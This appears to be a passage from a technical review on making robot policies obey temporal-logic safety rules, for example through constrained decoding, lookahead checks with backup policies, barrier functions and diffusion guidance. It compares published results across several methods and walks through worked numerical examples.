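| Avoidance, PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Geofence, SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
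| Geofence, FLaRe | 68.0 / 81.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
| Geofence, PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

Without constraints, the policies broke these rules in 22% to 32% of runs. That rate depends as much on the rules as on the policies. A robot looking for a clock often avoids a square metre of floor by chance, but the same three models never satisfied Yüksel and Aksaray's rule about visiting three regions. Torshizi and colleagues found similar trouble with robot arms. When they added spatial, temporal and logical requirements to manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, a VLA named SmolVLA often completed the task while breaking the requirements.

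Hard decoding completed more tasks than the filter in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The ICML slides give the gain as 0.5 to 3 points, which matches the avoidance results but not the geofence results. If the runs are independent, chance could easily produce a 5-point gap with 200 runs per method. The consistent direction is better evidence than any single gap, and a plausible reason for it is that hard decoding keeps the model's ranking of the allowed actions.

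Compared with no constraint, hard decoding lowered task success by 1 to 10 points under avoidance and by 5 to 13.5 points under the geofence. As with the randomly placed regions, part of the geofence loss is probably unavoidable, because the target may not be in any of the allowed rooms.

Soft decoding recovered 1.5 to 5 points of that success, and the robot broke the rule in 4.5% to 20% of runs. Kapoor and colleagues call this a better trade-off, but task success includes runs in which the robot cut through a forbidden region. Torshizi and colleagues use a stricter measure, safe success, which counts only runs that complete the task and satisfy every requirement. Every hard decoding run complied, so its safe success equals its task success. An unconstrained policy's safe success can't exceed its satisfaction rate. Under the avoidance rule, hard decoding's task success was higher than that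 rate for all three models, so its safe success was higher than the unconstrained policy's.

The published rates are not enough to determine whether soft decoding beats hard decoding on this measure. If compliance and task success were independent, PoliFormer's safe success under avoidance would be about 73% with soft decoding and 78.5% with hard decoding, and hard decoding would also lead in the other five comparisons, once by only 0.1 points. But the two may well be related, since a shortcut through a forbidden region can help the robot find its target. When a rule really matters, I would not expect a developer to accept violations in one of every five runs to gain 4 points of task success.

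Kapoor and colleagues also varied $\beta$ from 1 to 20. With PoliFormer, satisfaction and task success both rose up to $\beta = 10$, after which satisfaction kept rising but success fell. With FLaRe, increasing $\beta$ improved satisfaction but reduced success across the whole range. A developer therefore has to tune $\beta$ for each policy, and probably again for each formula, because the scores depend on the formula's units.

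### Adding the rule to a policy trained for safety

Training can also make a policy safer before anyone writes a formula. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a policy with constrained reinforcement learning, which solves

$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $b$ a limit on it. Each unsafe event adds 1 to the cost. The events include collisions in tight corners, collisions with obstacles that have left the camera's view, damage to fragile objects near the target, knocking down something precarious such as a knife on a table's edge, and contact with dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. A multiplier on the cost works like an adjustable fine, and training updates it in alternation with the policy.

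On their object-search tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured an average safety cost of 1.854 and a success rate of 86.5% for SafeVLA, compared with 12.356 and 82.2% for FLaRe. The cost was much lower with no loss of success, whereas hard decoding reduced success in all six comparisons. But the limit applies to the average cost over many runs, so an individual run can still exceed it. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average and attributes the remaining violations of earlier methods to their use of soft penalties. SafeVLA's developers also have to choose the hazards before training. The policy has learned to be careful around stoves in general, but it has no input through which a user could put the bedroom off limits for an afternoon.

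The two approaches can work together. In *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues report that applying SafeDec to SafeVLA cut SafeVLA's safety cost by 93%, from 0.205 to 0.015, and lowered task success by 4.5 percentage points, from 86.5% to 82.0%. The 0.205 is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 1.854 because the two groups measured cost differently.

### When every action is blocked

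Kapoor and colleagues prove by induction that a run under hard decoding satisfies the formula if the dynamics model is exact. Each allowed action extends a compliant run by one compliant state, so the run stays compliant. The proof assumes that at least one action is allowed at every step.

For region rules and this robot, the assumption holds as long as the robot has not yet broken the rule. Only two of SPOC's 20 actions move the base, 20 cm forward or back. Ehsani and colleagues use the others for turning, moving the arm, rotating the gripper, picking up, putting down and ending a task. None of these changes the robot's position on the floor, so none can take it into a forbidden region.

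The assumption fails once the robot is in violation, perhaps because a wheel slipped or someone drew the region around it. The score of "always avoid" over the whole run is then negative for every action, so all 20 logits become minus infinity. Softmax then divides zero by zero, and the published rule does not define what happens next. Scoring only the next state doesn't solve the problem, because a robot 0.4 m inside the region cannot get out in one move.

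A developer therefore has to add a fallback. Stopping is simple, but it may leave the robot in the place it was supposed to avoid. The robot would usually get out if it chose the action whose predicted state has the highest score and broke ties in favour of a turn towards the exit. Yüksel and Aksaray's algorithm switches to a backup policy when no action passes its check.

### Why one step can be too few

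On a machine that cannot stop, a one-step check can allow an action that makes a violation inevitable. For example, a cart rolls 0.2 m at every step. Before each step, it can turn by at most 30°. It is heading straight for a long wall that marks a forbidden region, 0.45 m away. Driving straight on passes the check because the cart would still be 0.25 m outside the region. From there, even the sharpest turn would carry it 0.17 m closer in the first step and 0.10 m closer in the second, 0.27 m in total. Hard decoding still allows the first of these steps, which leaves the cart about 0.08 m outside, and then has to block every action. To turn away safely, the cart would have had to start turning at 0.45 m.

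A household robot that can turn on the spot does not have this problem with regions, but it can still make the task impossible without violating any rule. For example, the no-return rule allows it to leave the kitchen while the object it is looking for is on the kitchen table. SafeDec then correctly blocks it from going back for the rest of the run.

A one-step check cannot enforce a deadline. Suppose a robot starts 10 m from the charger and must satisfy $F_{[0,150]}(\text{Charger})$. If the software scores the run as though it ended after the next step, every action counts as a violation, and hard decoding blocks them all at step 0. If it treats an undecided formula as acceptable, it blocks nothing until the last move before the deadline, when the robot either is within one move of the charger or can no longer reach it in time.

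Soft decoding does not help much either. The score of "eventually" is the maximum over the run so far, so it rises when a move brings the robot closer to the charger than it has been before. But at a distance of 10 m, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the exponential is so small that such a move changes the odds by less than 0.02%. Different settings could strengthen the effect, but it would still depend on straight-line distance, which could keep the robot against a wall when the route first leads away from the charger. The effect would also be the same at step 10 as at step 140. Yüksel and Aksaray point out that moving away from a charger is harmless early on but can make the robot miss its deadline later. To tell the two cases apart, the software has to know how many steps the rest of the route would take.

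## Meeting deadlines by checking that a way to comply remains

Yüksel and Aksaray get that number from a simulation. Their method, first posted in March 2026, needs a backup policy, a second policy that a developer builds only to satisfy the formula. Before each step, the software simulates taking each available action and then following the backup policy until the formula horizon. The recorded run and the simulated remainder form a complete trajectory, so the software can compute its robustness exactly. If the robustness is positive, the robot can take the action and still comply. The software keeps the actions that pass and samples one of them according to the base policy's preferences.

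Most of the time the backup policy never drives the robot. Its job is to show that a compliant ending exists.

### From the test to a new distribution

Let $p_i$ be the base policy's probability for action $i$, and let $J_i$ be 1 if the action passes the test and 0 if it fails. Yüksel and Aksaray choose the distribution $\pi$ that diverges least from $p$ while putting all its probability on passing actions:

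$$\min_\pi \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{p_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i J_i = 1, \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1.$$

This is the smallest-change problem for whole runs, applied to a single action. The solution therefore conditions $p$ on the set $S$ of passing actions:

$$\pi_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \pi_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The divergence for the step is $-\log \sum_{j\in S} p_j$. SafeDec's hard decoding renormalises in the same way, so the two methods differ only in the test for membership in $S$. Both make the smallest possible change to the distribution at each step, though not over the whole run.

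The general form of the problem requires only that the average of $J$ reach a threshold $\delta$, which would leave some probability on failing actions. This risk compounds over many steps. With $\delta = 0.99$ and a base policy that strongly prefers failing actions for 50 steps, the robot would avoid them all in only $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, of runs. Yüksel and Aksaray set $\delta$ to 1.

### The charger six metres ahead

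Suppose the charger is 6 m straight ahead and each move covers 0.2 m, so the drive takes 30 moves. The backup policy undoes any detour and then drives straight to the charger.

| Next action | Actions needed, including this one | With 32 left | With 31 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead | 30 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move back | 32 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Turn left or right, by 6° or 30° | 32 | Allowed | Blocked |

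With 32 actions left, every action passes the check, so the base policy's distribution is unchanged. With 31 left, only "move ahead" passes. If the base policy gave it a probability of 0.2, the software raises that to 1, and the new distribution diverges from the base policy's by $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms).

The robot has no more choice at the next step, because it has 30 actions left and needs 29, so a detour of two actions is still too long. It must keep moving ahead until it reaches the charger, with one action to spare. If the base policy gave "move ahead" a probability of 0.2 every time, the negative log probability of the 30 steps would be 48.3 nats. The base policy would then make the drive unaided with a probability of about $10^{-21}$, which is too low for rejection sampling to find this run in practice.

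A deadline has no effect on the robot for a long time and then determines every move. Once the robot arrives, a plain "reach the charger" requirement is satisfied and no longer restricts the base policy. Under "dock and stay", the software blocks moves that would take the robot off the charger. It still allows turning on the spot, so the robot can keep looking around the room while it charges.

### The algorithm from start to finish

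At every step, the software asks the base policy for its distribution and then does one of four things:

1. If the recorded run has already satisfied the formula, it samples from the unmodified distribution.
2. If the formula is still open and the horizon has not passed, it tests every action and samples from the renormalised distribution.
3. If no action passes, it takes the backup policy's action.
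4. If the horizon has passed, it samples from the unmodified distribution.

A requirement must count as "already satisfied" only if nothing the robot does later can violate it. A program that checked only the steps recorded so far would stop enforcing a ban immediately, because the robot would not have broken it yet.

SPOC and similar models have an "end" action for declaring a task complete, which they may sample before the formula is satisfied. The backup policy then takes over and drives the robot until it satisfies the formula or reaches the horizon. A robot that finds its bowl at step 40 therefore still makes its charging stop at step 80 or later. A separate time limit, longer than the horizon, ends runs in which the base policy gets stuck.

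When the horizon passes before the task is finished, all restrictions disappear. The developer can prevent this by extending a ban to the maximum length of a run, or by starting a new formula whenever the old one expires. Starting a new formula is safe only if its backup policy succeeds from wherever the robot is at that moment. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) face the same problem in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition*, where they split a long formula into pieces with separate time windows. They restrict the states in which each piece may end so that the next piece remains feasible.

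With six actions and a horizon of 160, the first decision requires up to 960 simulated steps, and a full run requires up to about 77,000. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the total for a full run. Yüksel and Aksaray keep the computation manageable by simulating a circle that moves over a two-dimensional floor plan, with no images, but they expect the amount of computation to become a problem for longer tasks or more complicated machines.

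### Why every run complies

The proof is by induction on the claim that the complete trajectory would satisfy the formula if the robot followed the backup policy from the current step on. This claim is true at step 0 by assumption.

Suppose the statement is true at step $t$. Then the action the backup policy would choose passes the test, because taking it and continuing with the backup policy is the same as following the backup policy from step $t$. At least one action therefore passes, so the fallback is never needed. Whichever passing action the software samples, the backup policy can complete the run from the resulting state, because the test checks for this. The statement is therefore true at step $t+1$. At the horizon nothing remains to simulate, so the statement means that the recorded trajectory satisfies the formula. If the task ends early, the backup policy takes over from a state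 where the statement is true and satisfies the formula as simulated.

In the March version, Yüksel and Aksaray assume that the dynamics model is exact and that the formula is satisfiable from the starting state. The second assumption is slightly too weak, because a badly trained backup policy can fail to satisfy a satisfiable formula. Every action may then fail the test at step 0, in which case the software falls back on the same policy and the robot breaks the rule. The proof requires the backup policy itself to satisfy the formula from the starting state. The developer can check this with one simulation before the robot moves, and refuse to start the run if the policy fails.

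The backup policy must also be deterministic. If it chose its actions at random, one successful simulation would not guarantee that the next one from the same state would succeed. Yüksel and Aksaray use a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The assumption of exact dynamics is the most obvious idealisation, because a slipping wheel does the most damage when the robot has no spare steps. The accuracy of the map matters just as much. Yüksel and Aksaray assume a static house in which the map shows the walls and large furniture, and only the small objects are unknown. If someone leaves a chair in the corridor, the simulated robot drives through it and the test passes an action that it should have blocked.

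The check also assumes that the simulation can predict everything the formula mentions. It can predict the robot's position but not whether a fire will break out. The smoke rule gives the robot 30 steps to reach the exit. If the simulation contains no smoke, the check passes every action, including one that takes the robot to a point 40 steps from the exit. For such rules, the developer has to plan for the worst case, for example by never letting the robot go further than 30 steps from an exit.

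### What a cautious backup policy costs

An action passes only if this backup policy can still comply afterward. Other policies might comply where this one cannot, so the test can block safe actions. It never passes an unsafe action while the premises hold.

Suppose the shortest route to the charger takes 30 actions, but the backup policy goes around the dining table and takes 45. The software then starts blocking detours when 46 actions are left, although the robot could have roamed until 31 were left. The software also blocks detours earlier than necessary if there are two chargers and the backup policy always heads for the first, so a robot a metre from the second charger may have to turn around.

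A developer can reduce this loss by testing with several backup policies and keeping an action if any of them succeeds. The proof still holds because the successful policy's next action will also pass the test.

### Why the backup policy needs a memory

Yüksel and Aksaray define their backup policy as a function of the robot's state and the time step, which do not always determine what remains to be done. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the example of a robot that must reach region A and then region B, so it has to remember whether it has already been to A.

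A backup policy without memory can follow a timetable. For the rule about visiting three regions within 180 steps, it could go to $R_1$ by step 60, $R_2$ by step 120 and $R_3$ by step 180. This is enough for the guarantee, but it makes poor use of regions the robot happens to visit early. Suppose the search for a laptop takes the robot through $R_3$ at step 20. A backup policy that remembered the visit would allow the robot to reach $R_2$ as late as step 180. The timetable still switches to $R_3$ at step 120, so the software has to force the robot into $R_2$ before then.

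Memory matters even more when the backup policy comes from reinforcement learning. Standard algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state, but robustness depends on the history. Meng and colleagues add to the state a clock and flags that record which subgoals the robot has reached and which prohibitions it has violated. They trained on ten formulas for a point moving in a plane. With the same reward terms, the success rate was 84.6% with the clock and the flags, 47.5% with the clock alone and 11.4% with neither.

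Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, derive the memory automatically by translating the formula into a timed automaton, a machine with a finite set of locations and a clock. For the smoke rule, such a machine would start a clock when it detects smoke and drop the obligation when the robot reaches the exit. The learning algorithm receives the active locations and their clock values as part of the state. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Their construction covers all of STL, including the repeated visits that TGPO leaves out.

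### Planning a way to comply

The classical way to satisfy an STL formula is to have a solver compute the whole trajectory. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, translate the formula into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A predicate that holds when $\mu(x_t) > 0$ gets a binary variable $z_t$ at each step, with two constraints:

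$$\mu(x_t) \le M z_t - \epsilon, \qquad -\mu(x_t) \le M(1 - z_t) - \epsilon.$$

Here $M$ is a very large number and $\epsilon$ a very small one. The second constraint forces $\mu(x_t)$ to be at least $\epsilon$ when $z_t = 1$, and the first forces it to be at most $-\epsilon$ when $z_t = 0$. Further inequalities combine these variables according to the operators, so that the variable for "eventually" is 1 exactly when the variable for at least one of its steps is 1. A last constraint sets the variable for the whole formula to 1. The robot executes the first action of the solution, and the solver runs again with the past held fixed, so that it accounts for progress already made.

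*A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (Kurtz and Lin, 2021) describes the standard approach as sound and complete, meaning that its solutions satisfy the formula and that it finds a solution if the encoded problem has one. Such a planner would be an ideal backup policy because it would not block any action that is safe under its model.

The lookahead test may be too slow, because it would have to solve a mixed-integer program up to six times per step. These programs are NP-hard, so the solving time can grow exponentially with their size. With a rectangular charger and a rectangular bedroom, the charging rule has eight comparisons and 161 recorded states, and it needs 1,288 binary variables, one for each comparison at each state. In a test by Raman and colleagues with only 30 steps and no dynamics, a formula with three "eventually" operators took 0.22 seconds to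 solve, but 239 seconds when the encoding also computed robustness.

Some formulas are much easier to handle because they need no binary variables. Raman and colleagues show this for formulas that contain only "and" and "always" over linear comparisons, provided the dynamics are linear. Staying inside one rectangular room is such a rule, but staying out of one requires an "or", because the robot may be on any of four sides. The household robot's dynamics are also not linear, since its heading enters the equations through sines and cosines, so a linear planner could only approximate them.

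Kurtz and Lin made the program larger but easier for the solver to narrow down, and cut computing time by several orders of magnitude for a robot on a grid. Their later *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022) instead reduces the number of binary variables.

### Replacing the simulation with a formula

For simple machines, a calculation can take the place of the simulation. A control barrier function is a function of the state that software keeps at or above zero by correcting the robot's actions. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the time left minus the travel time in the worst case. For a single charger that does not move, this is

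$$b(x, t) = \tau(t) - \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{Charger})}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau(t)$ is the time left, $u_{\max}$ the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ the largest speed at which a disturbance can push it back. At 6 m from the charger, with a top speed of 0.2 m per step and a disturbance of up to 0.02 m per step, the robot needs 33.3 steps in the worst case. The barrier is 6.7 with 40 steps left and has turned negative with 33 left.

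For a sequence of visits, Yüksel and colleagues add the worst-case travel times between the targets and apply the tightest resulting limit. If the charger is on a moving vehicle, they add the distance the vehicle could cover in the time left. They developed the method to keep a robot compliant while it is still learning, when its actions are close to random.

The calculation is fast and, unlike the simulation of Yüksel and Aksaray, allows for disturbances. But it assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the way is clear. If the robot has to turn first, the calculation must be corrected for the turning time. In a house, the straight-line distance is also often much shorter than the route.

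### Learning a backup policy

Yüksel and Aksaray train theirs by reinforcement learning, with a reward from Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r = \rho(x_t) + \gamma(t) - \rho_{\max}, \qquad \gamma(t) = (\gamma_0 - \gamma_\infty)\,e^{-lt} + \gamma_\infty.$$

Here $\rho(x_t)$ is the robustness of the condition inside the temporal operator, such as being at the charger, and $\rho_{\max}$ is its highest possible value. The funnel $\gamma$ starts wide enough to accept any position and narrows over time. The developer picks a step $t^*$ inside the formula's window and sets the funnel's decay rate $l$ so that a positive reward requires positive robustness from $t^*$ on.

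For a charger with a radius of 0.5 m, the reward simplifies to $\gamma(t)$ minus the distance to the charger. Suppose the house extends up to 10 m from the charger, $t^*$ is 150 and $\gamma_\infty$ is 0.1 m. To keep earning a positive reward, the robot must be within 3.5 m of the charger at step 50, within 1.3 m at step 100 and within 0.5 m at step 150. The policy gets feedback at every step, whereas a reward for the final score would come only at the end. When Saxena and colleagues removed the funnel in a test and rewarded robustness alone, a wheeled robot failed to learn its task.

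The funnel needs a clock but no record of the past. However, the developer has to decide in advance when each visit should happen. Where time windows overlap, Saxena and colleagues use the smallest of the rewards. This works for reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, but taking the smallest reward would pull the robot towards both places at once if the overlapping windows were for visits to different places.

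TGPO also searches for the timing. It turns a formula into subgoals with specific times, such as reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120, and trains one policy that takes those times as input. A second network estimates how well each set of times will work, and the program picks the most promising set before the run. The success rate was 87.5% for the point in the plane and 61.6% for a simulated four-legged robot with 29 state variables.

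Neither method comes with a guarantee. A policy that fails in one run out of eight can still serve as a backup, because the lookahead test checks the particular run, not the policy's average success. A weak backup policy therefore leads to blocked actions and refused starts rather than violations. TGPO could also supply several timetables for the same formula, and each would serve as another backup policy.

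### Results

The March version tests SPOC in simulated houses. In the first case, the robot had to find a bowl and visit either of two chargers twice, which Yüksel and Aksaray write as

$$F_{[0,60]}(\text{Charger}_1 \vee \text{Charger}_2) \wedge F_{[80,140]}(\text{Charger}_1 \vee \text{Charger}_2).$$

In the second, it had to find a pan, visit three regions in the windows $[0,50]$, $[50,100]$ and $[100,150]$, and stay out of a forbidden region until step 150. The November 2026 revision adds other policies, including FLaRe. Each configuration had 200 runs, and every run with the lookahead test satisfied its formula. The unmodified SPOC never satisfied either March formula.

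| Experiment | Policy | Task success, unmodified | Task success, with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, two charger visits | SPOC | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| March, three timed visits and a ban | SPOC | 99.0% | 82.5% |
| November, two constrained configurations | SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% and 59.0% |
| November, two constrained configurations | FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% and 95.5% |

The perfect satisfaction rate is expected from the proof, because the software's motion model matches the simulator's. It confirms that the backup policies worked and that the program has no serious bugs, but it provides little evidence of how a physical robot would perform.

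The losses in task success vary widely. In the bowl search the difference is two runs out of 200, which could easily be chance. Yüksel and Aksaray report that in the failed runs the robot either did not find the bowl in time or mistook another object for it. In the pan search, success drops by 16.5 points, which is far too much for chance. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute this drop to the harder formula, which forces larger changes to the model's distribution and so leads to behaviour unlike what the model learned. This is plausible, but satisfying the formula also takes time away from the search, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

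The November results suggest that the model's training matters a great deal. SPOC lost 10 and 22.5 points, while FLaRe lost 1 and 4.5. After the software has sent a robot through three rooms, the robot's history is unlike any of SPOC's shortest-path demonstrations. FLaRe's extra reinforcement learning probably exposed it to many more detours and dead ends and taught it to continue after them.

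## Steering policies that generate continuous motion

The lookahead test of Yüksel and Aksaray tries every move on a short list. A policy like π0.5 generates continuous motion, so no program can test every possible action chunk. Software can instead adjust the unfinished chunk between denoising steps. Gradient guidance pushes the chunk in the direction that raises its robustness, while constrained flow matching computes the smallest change that removes every predicted collision.

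### Guidance inside the denoising loop

Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, write one guided diffusion step as

$$a^{k-1} = \mu_\theta(a^k, s_t, k) + \lambda\,\nabla_{a^k} J(\phi, a^k, s_t) + \sigma^k \epsilon.$$

Here $a^k$ is the chunk with $k$ denoising steps to go, $s_t$ is the robot's current state, $\mu_\theta$ is the policy's slightly cleaner version of the chunk, and $\sigma^k\epsilon$ is fresh noise. An unguided policy uses the same equation without the term in $J$, which is the robustness of the formula $\phi$ on the predicted motion. Computing that term takes three operations:

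1. A dynamics model predicts the states that the half-denoised actions would produce.
2. An STL program computes the robustness of those states, with smoothed minimums and maximums.
3. Automatic differentiation works back through both calculations and finds how much each number in the chunk affects the score.

The strength $\lambda$ determines how far the chunk moves. In a flow-matching policy, the program adds the gradient to the direction $v_\theta$ instead.

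Suppose a gripper starts 8 cm above a workbench and must always stay more than 5 cm above it. The table shows a half-denoised chunk of four actions. For simplicity, the example uses the exact minimum, with $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change in height (cm) | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Predicted height (cm) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Gradient of the score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
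| Change in height after guidance (cm) | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| New predicted height (cm) | 7.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The score rises from −1.0 to 0.2 cm. The lowest point comes after the third action, and its height depends equally on the first three, so all three change. The fourth action comes too late to affect that height. The gripper therefore starts correcting its path two actions before the violation, which SafeDec's one-step check could not do. The policy then continues denoising from the altered chunk and can adapt the rest of the motion to the change.

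Feng, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *LTLDoG*, derive the extra term from Bayes' rule. If $y = 1$ means that the finished trajectory satisfies the formula, then

$$\nabla \log p(\tau^k \mid y = 1) = \nabla \log p(\tau^k) + \nabla \log p(y = 1 \mid \tau^k).$$

The diffusion model has learned $\nabla \log p(\tau^k)$. Computing $p(y = 1 \mid \tau^k)$ exactly would require averaging over every clean trajectory that the noisy one could become. Instead, Feng and colleagues use a single estimate of the clean trajectory and treat its score as the log-probability, up to a constant. The full average would give the soft target, which reweights the base policy by exponentiated robustness.

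The single estimate can be misleading because it is the mean of the possible outcomes. If the noisy path could still pass a table on either side, the mean runs through the table. The gradient then responds to a collision that would not occur on either finished path. This problem shrinks as the noise decreases.

### From simulated traffic to planned routes

STL guidance began in traffic simulation. In *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) set out to simulate realistic traffic that follows rules chosen by the user, so that developers can test self-driving cars in it. They trained a diffusion model on nuScenes, a dataset with 5.5 hours of recorded driving. The model denoises each car's acceleration and turning rate in 100 steps, and a unicycle model computes the resulting positions. The program limits the guidance correction at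 each step to that step's noise scale, then picks the guided sample with the best score at the end.

Zhong and colleagues tested guidance and ranking separately with a speed limit. They measured violations by adding up how far the cars exceeded the limit, and they counted a collision or a car leaving the road as a failure.

| Method | Speed-limit violation | Cars that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.380 | 30% |
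| Ranking only | 1.327 | 29% |
| Guidance only | 0.039 | 22% |
| Guidance and ranking | 0.019 | 16% |

Guidance did nearly all the work. Ranking helped once the samples were already close to compliant.

Feng and colleagues applied guidance to whole routes through mazes, up to 512 steps long. Their rules are in linear temporal logic for finite runs, but they score them with soft minimums and maximums as in STL. Their diffusion model generates the states directly, and a separate controller then tries to follow the planned route. The results for avoiding forbidden blocks show how much can go wrong between the plan and its execution:

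| Method | Planned routes that comply | Executed routes that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (no constraint) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| SafeDiffuser (barrier functions) | 99.4% | 12.3% |
| LTLDoG, gradient of the score | 99.0% | 73.0% |
| LTLDoG, learned guide | 98.8% | 92.0% |

SafeDiffuser's routes contained jumps that the controller could not follow. LTLDoG had a similar gap between planning and execution when rules specified the order of visits. In the largest maze, 73.8% of the routes it planned using the gradient of the score satisfied the formula, but only 32.6% of the executed routes did. Walls made some of those formulas impossible to satisfy, but a generated route can pass through walls. A high score therefore means little unless the robot's actions can produce the planned states.

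Like Zhong and colleagues, Meng and Fan (2025) avoid such jumps in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* by generating controls and computing the states from a known model of the car. They found that guiding only the last five of 100 denoising steps was enough. In 26 difficult driving scenes, 76.3% of their generated trajectories satisfied the rules, compared with 70.4% for the method of Zhong and colleagues and 44.8% for their own policy without guidance. Each decision took 0.38 seconds instead of 9.28. The simulated car makes a decision every half second, so only the faster method could run in real time. Meng and Fan list the lack of guarantees as a limitation.

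### Guiding a policy that generates only actions

A few equations describe a car's motion, but the tilt of a can in a gripper depends on the grasp, the friction and the can's shape. VLAs such as π0.5 generate only actions, so they do not predict this tilt. Zoellner and colleagues therefore use a world model, a dynamics model learned from the same demonstrations as the policy, and apply it repeatedly to predict the states over a whole chunk. The model is differentiable, so the robustness gradient can pass through it to the actions. After denoising, they also take a few gradient steps on the finished chunk.

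In their test, a simulated arm had to pick up a can and drop it into a box while keeping the can within 5° of upright. The formula is $G(R_{zz} > \cos 5^\circ)$, where $R_{zz}$ is the cosine of the tilt. Zoellner and colleagues ran each method 50 times:

| Method | Average tilt | Task success | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 8.51° | 100% | 84% |
| Sample-and-rank | 8.42° | 98% | 82% |
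| Guidance | 1.93° | 100% | 4% |

The improvement is far too large to be chance, and task success did not fall. With two violations in 50 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the test covered only one task and one safety formula. The choice of predicate also affects tuning. Since $\cos 5^\circ$ is 0.9962, even a perfectly upright can has a robustness of only 0.0038, so a guidance strength that works for margins in centimetres would have almost no effect here.

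*Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses gradients to steer SmolVLA, a flow-matching VLA, without a world model to predict states. A separate critic network learns from the outcomes of past runs to estimate how good an action chunk is, and its gradient corrects the flow. The critic only covers the objective it learned, whereas with a world model, a user can write a new formula and apply it immediately.

### Why choosing among samples failed

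Sample-and-rank applies best-of-N selection to action chunks. It used the same objective as guidance but lowered the violation rate only from 84% to 82%. This reduction is small given that the base policy kept the can upright in 16% of its runs. Choosing the best of ten complete, independent runs would yield a compliant one 83% of the time.

Much of the failure probably comes from the robot having to choose one action chunk at a time. While the gripper approaches, the can stands upright on the table whatever the robot will do later, so every candidate gets the same score. By the time the predictions show a tilt, the robot may already hold the can in a way that makes most of its likely next motions tilt it. Ranking can then choose only the least bad candidate, while a gradient can turn the wrist back further than any of the candidates would.

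Zoellner and colleagues suggest more cautiously that guidance may recover behaviours that are rare in the policy's distribution. They do not report how many candidate chunks they ranked, so a small number may also have contributed. Du and Song (2025) make the same point about rare behaviours in *DynaGuide*. Their method uses the gradient of a learned dynamics model to steer a policy towards images of desired outcomes and away from images of undesired ones.

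Ranking has the advantages that every candidate is a motion the unmodified policy would produce and that the software can evaluate all candidates in parallel. By contrast, *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (2025) points out that refining a chunk with gradients requires one world-model prediction after another. The two approaches also combine well, since a program can refine several candidates and then choose the best.

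*RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) found that π0's action error kept falling as the number of samples grew, assuming a perfect judge picked the best one. In the same experiments, which compared several steering methods, steering reduced the error in states where the policy was failing but increased it in states where the policy was succeeding. This suggests steering an action chunk only when the prediction shows a violation.

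### How gradients go wrong

A gradient only indicates which small change would help. Suppose a planned path runs slightly left of a bottle's centre, with a wall further left. The gradient pushes the path left, because that is the shorter way out of the bottle, and the arm ends up with no room between the bottle and the wall. Passing on the right would work, but the first small shift to the right lowers the score. The same problem arises with "or", which is scored by the maximum of its options. If a robot may use either of two chargers, the gradient favours the one with the better margin, even if a wall blocks the way to it. Starting from several random chunks helps, since some of them may already be on a side that works.

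Strong guidance can also push the half-finished chunk into a region that the policy never encountered in training. Du and Song explain that the policy's noise predictions then become wrong, and the errors compound over the remaining steps until the motion is jerky or incoherent. Borrowing a remedy from earlier work, they repeat each denoising step several times, which gives the policy more chances to restore a plausible motion and allows stronger guidance. Zhong and colleagues' limit on each correction serves a similar purpose.

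Neither remedy removes the trade-off. When Zhong and colleagues guided cars to waypoints, the measure of how far the cars missed them fell from 7.05 to 1.94, but the share that crashed or left the road rose from 30% to 39%. In the speed-limit test, increasing the gradient steps from one to three per denoising step reduced the violation from 0.019 to 0.016, but failures rose from 16% to 20%. The cars' acceleration patterns also became less like those in the recorded data.

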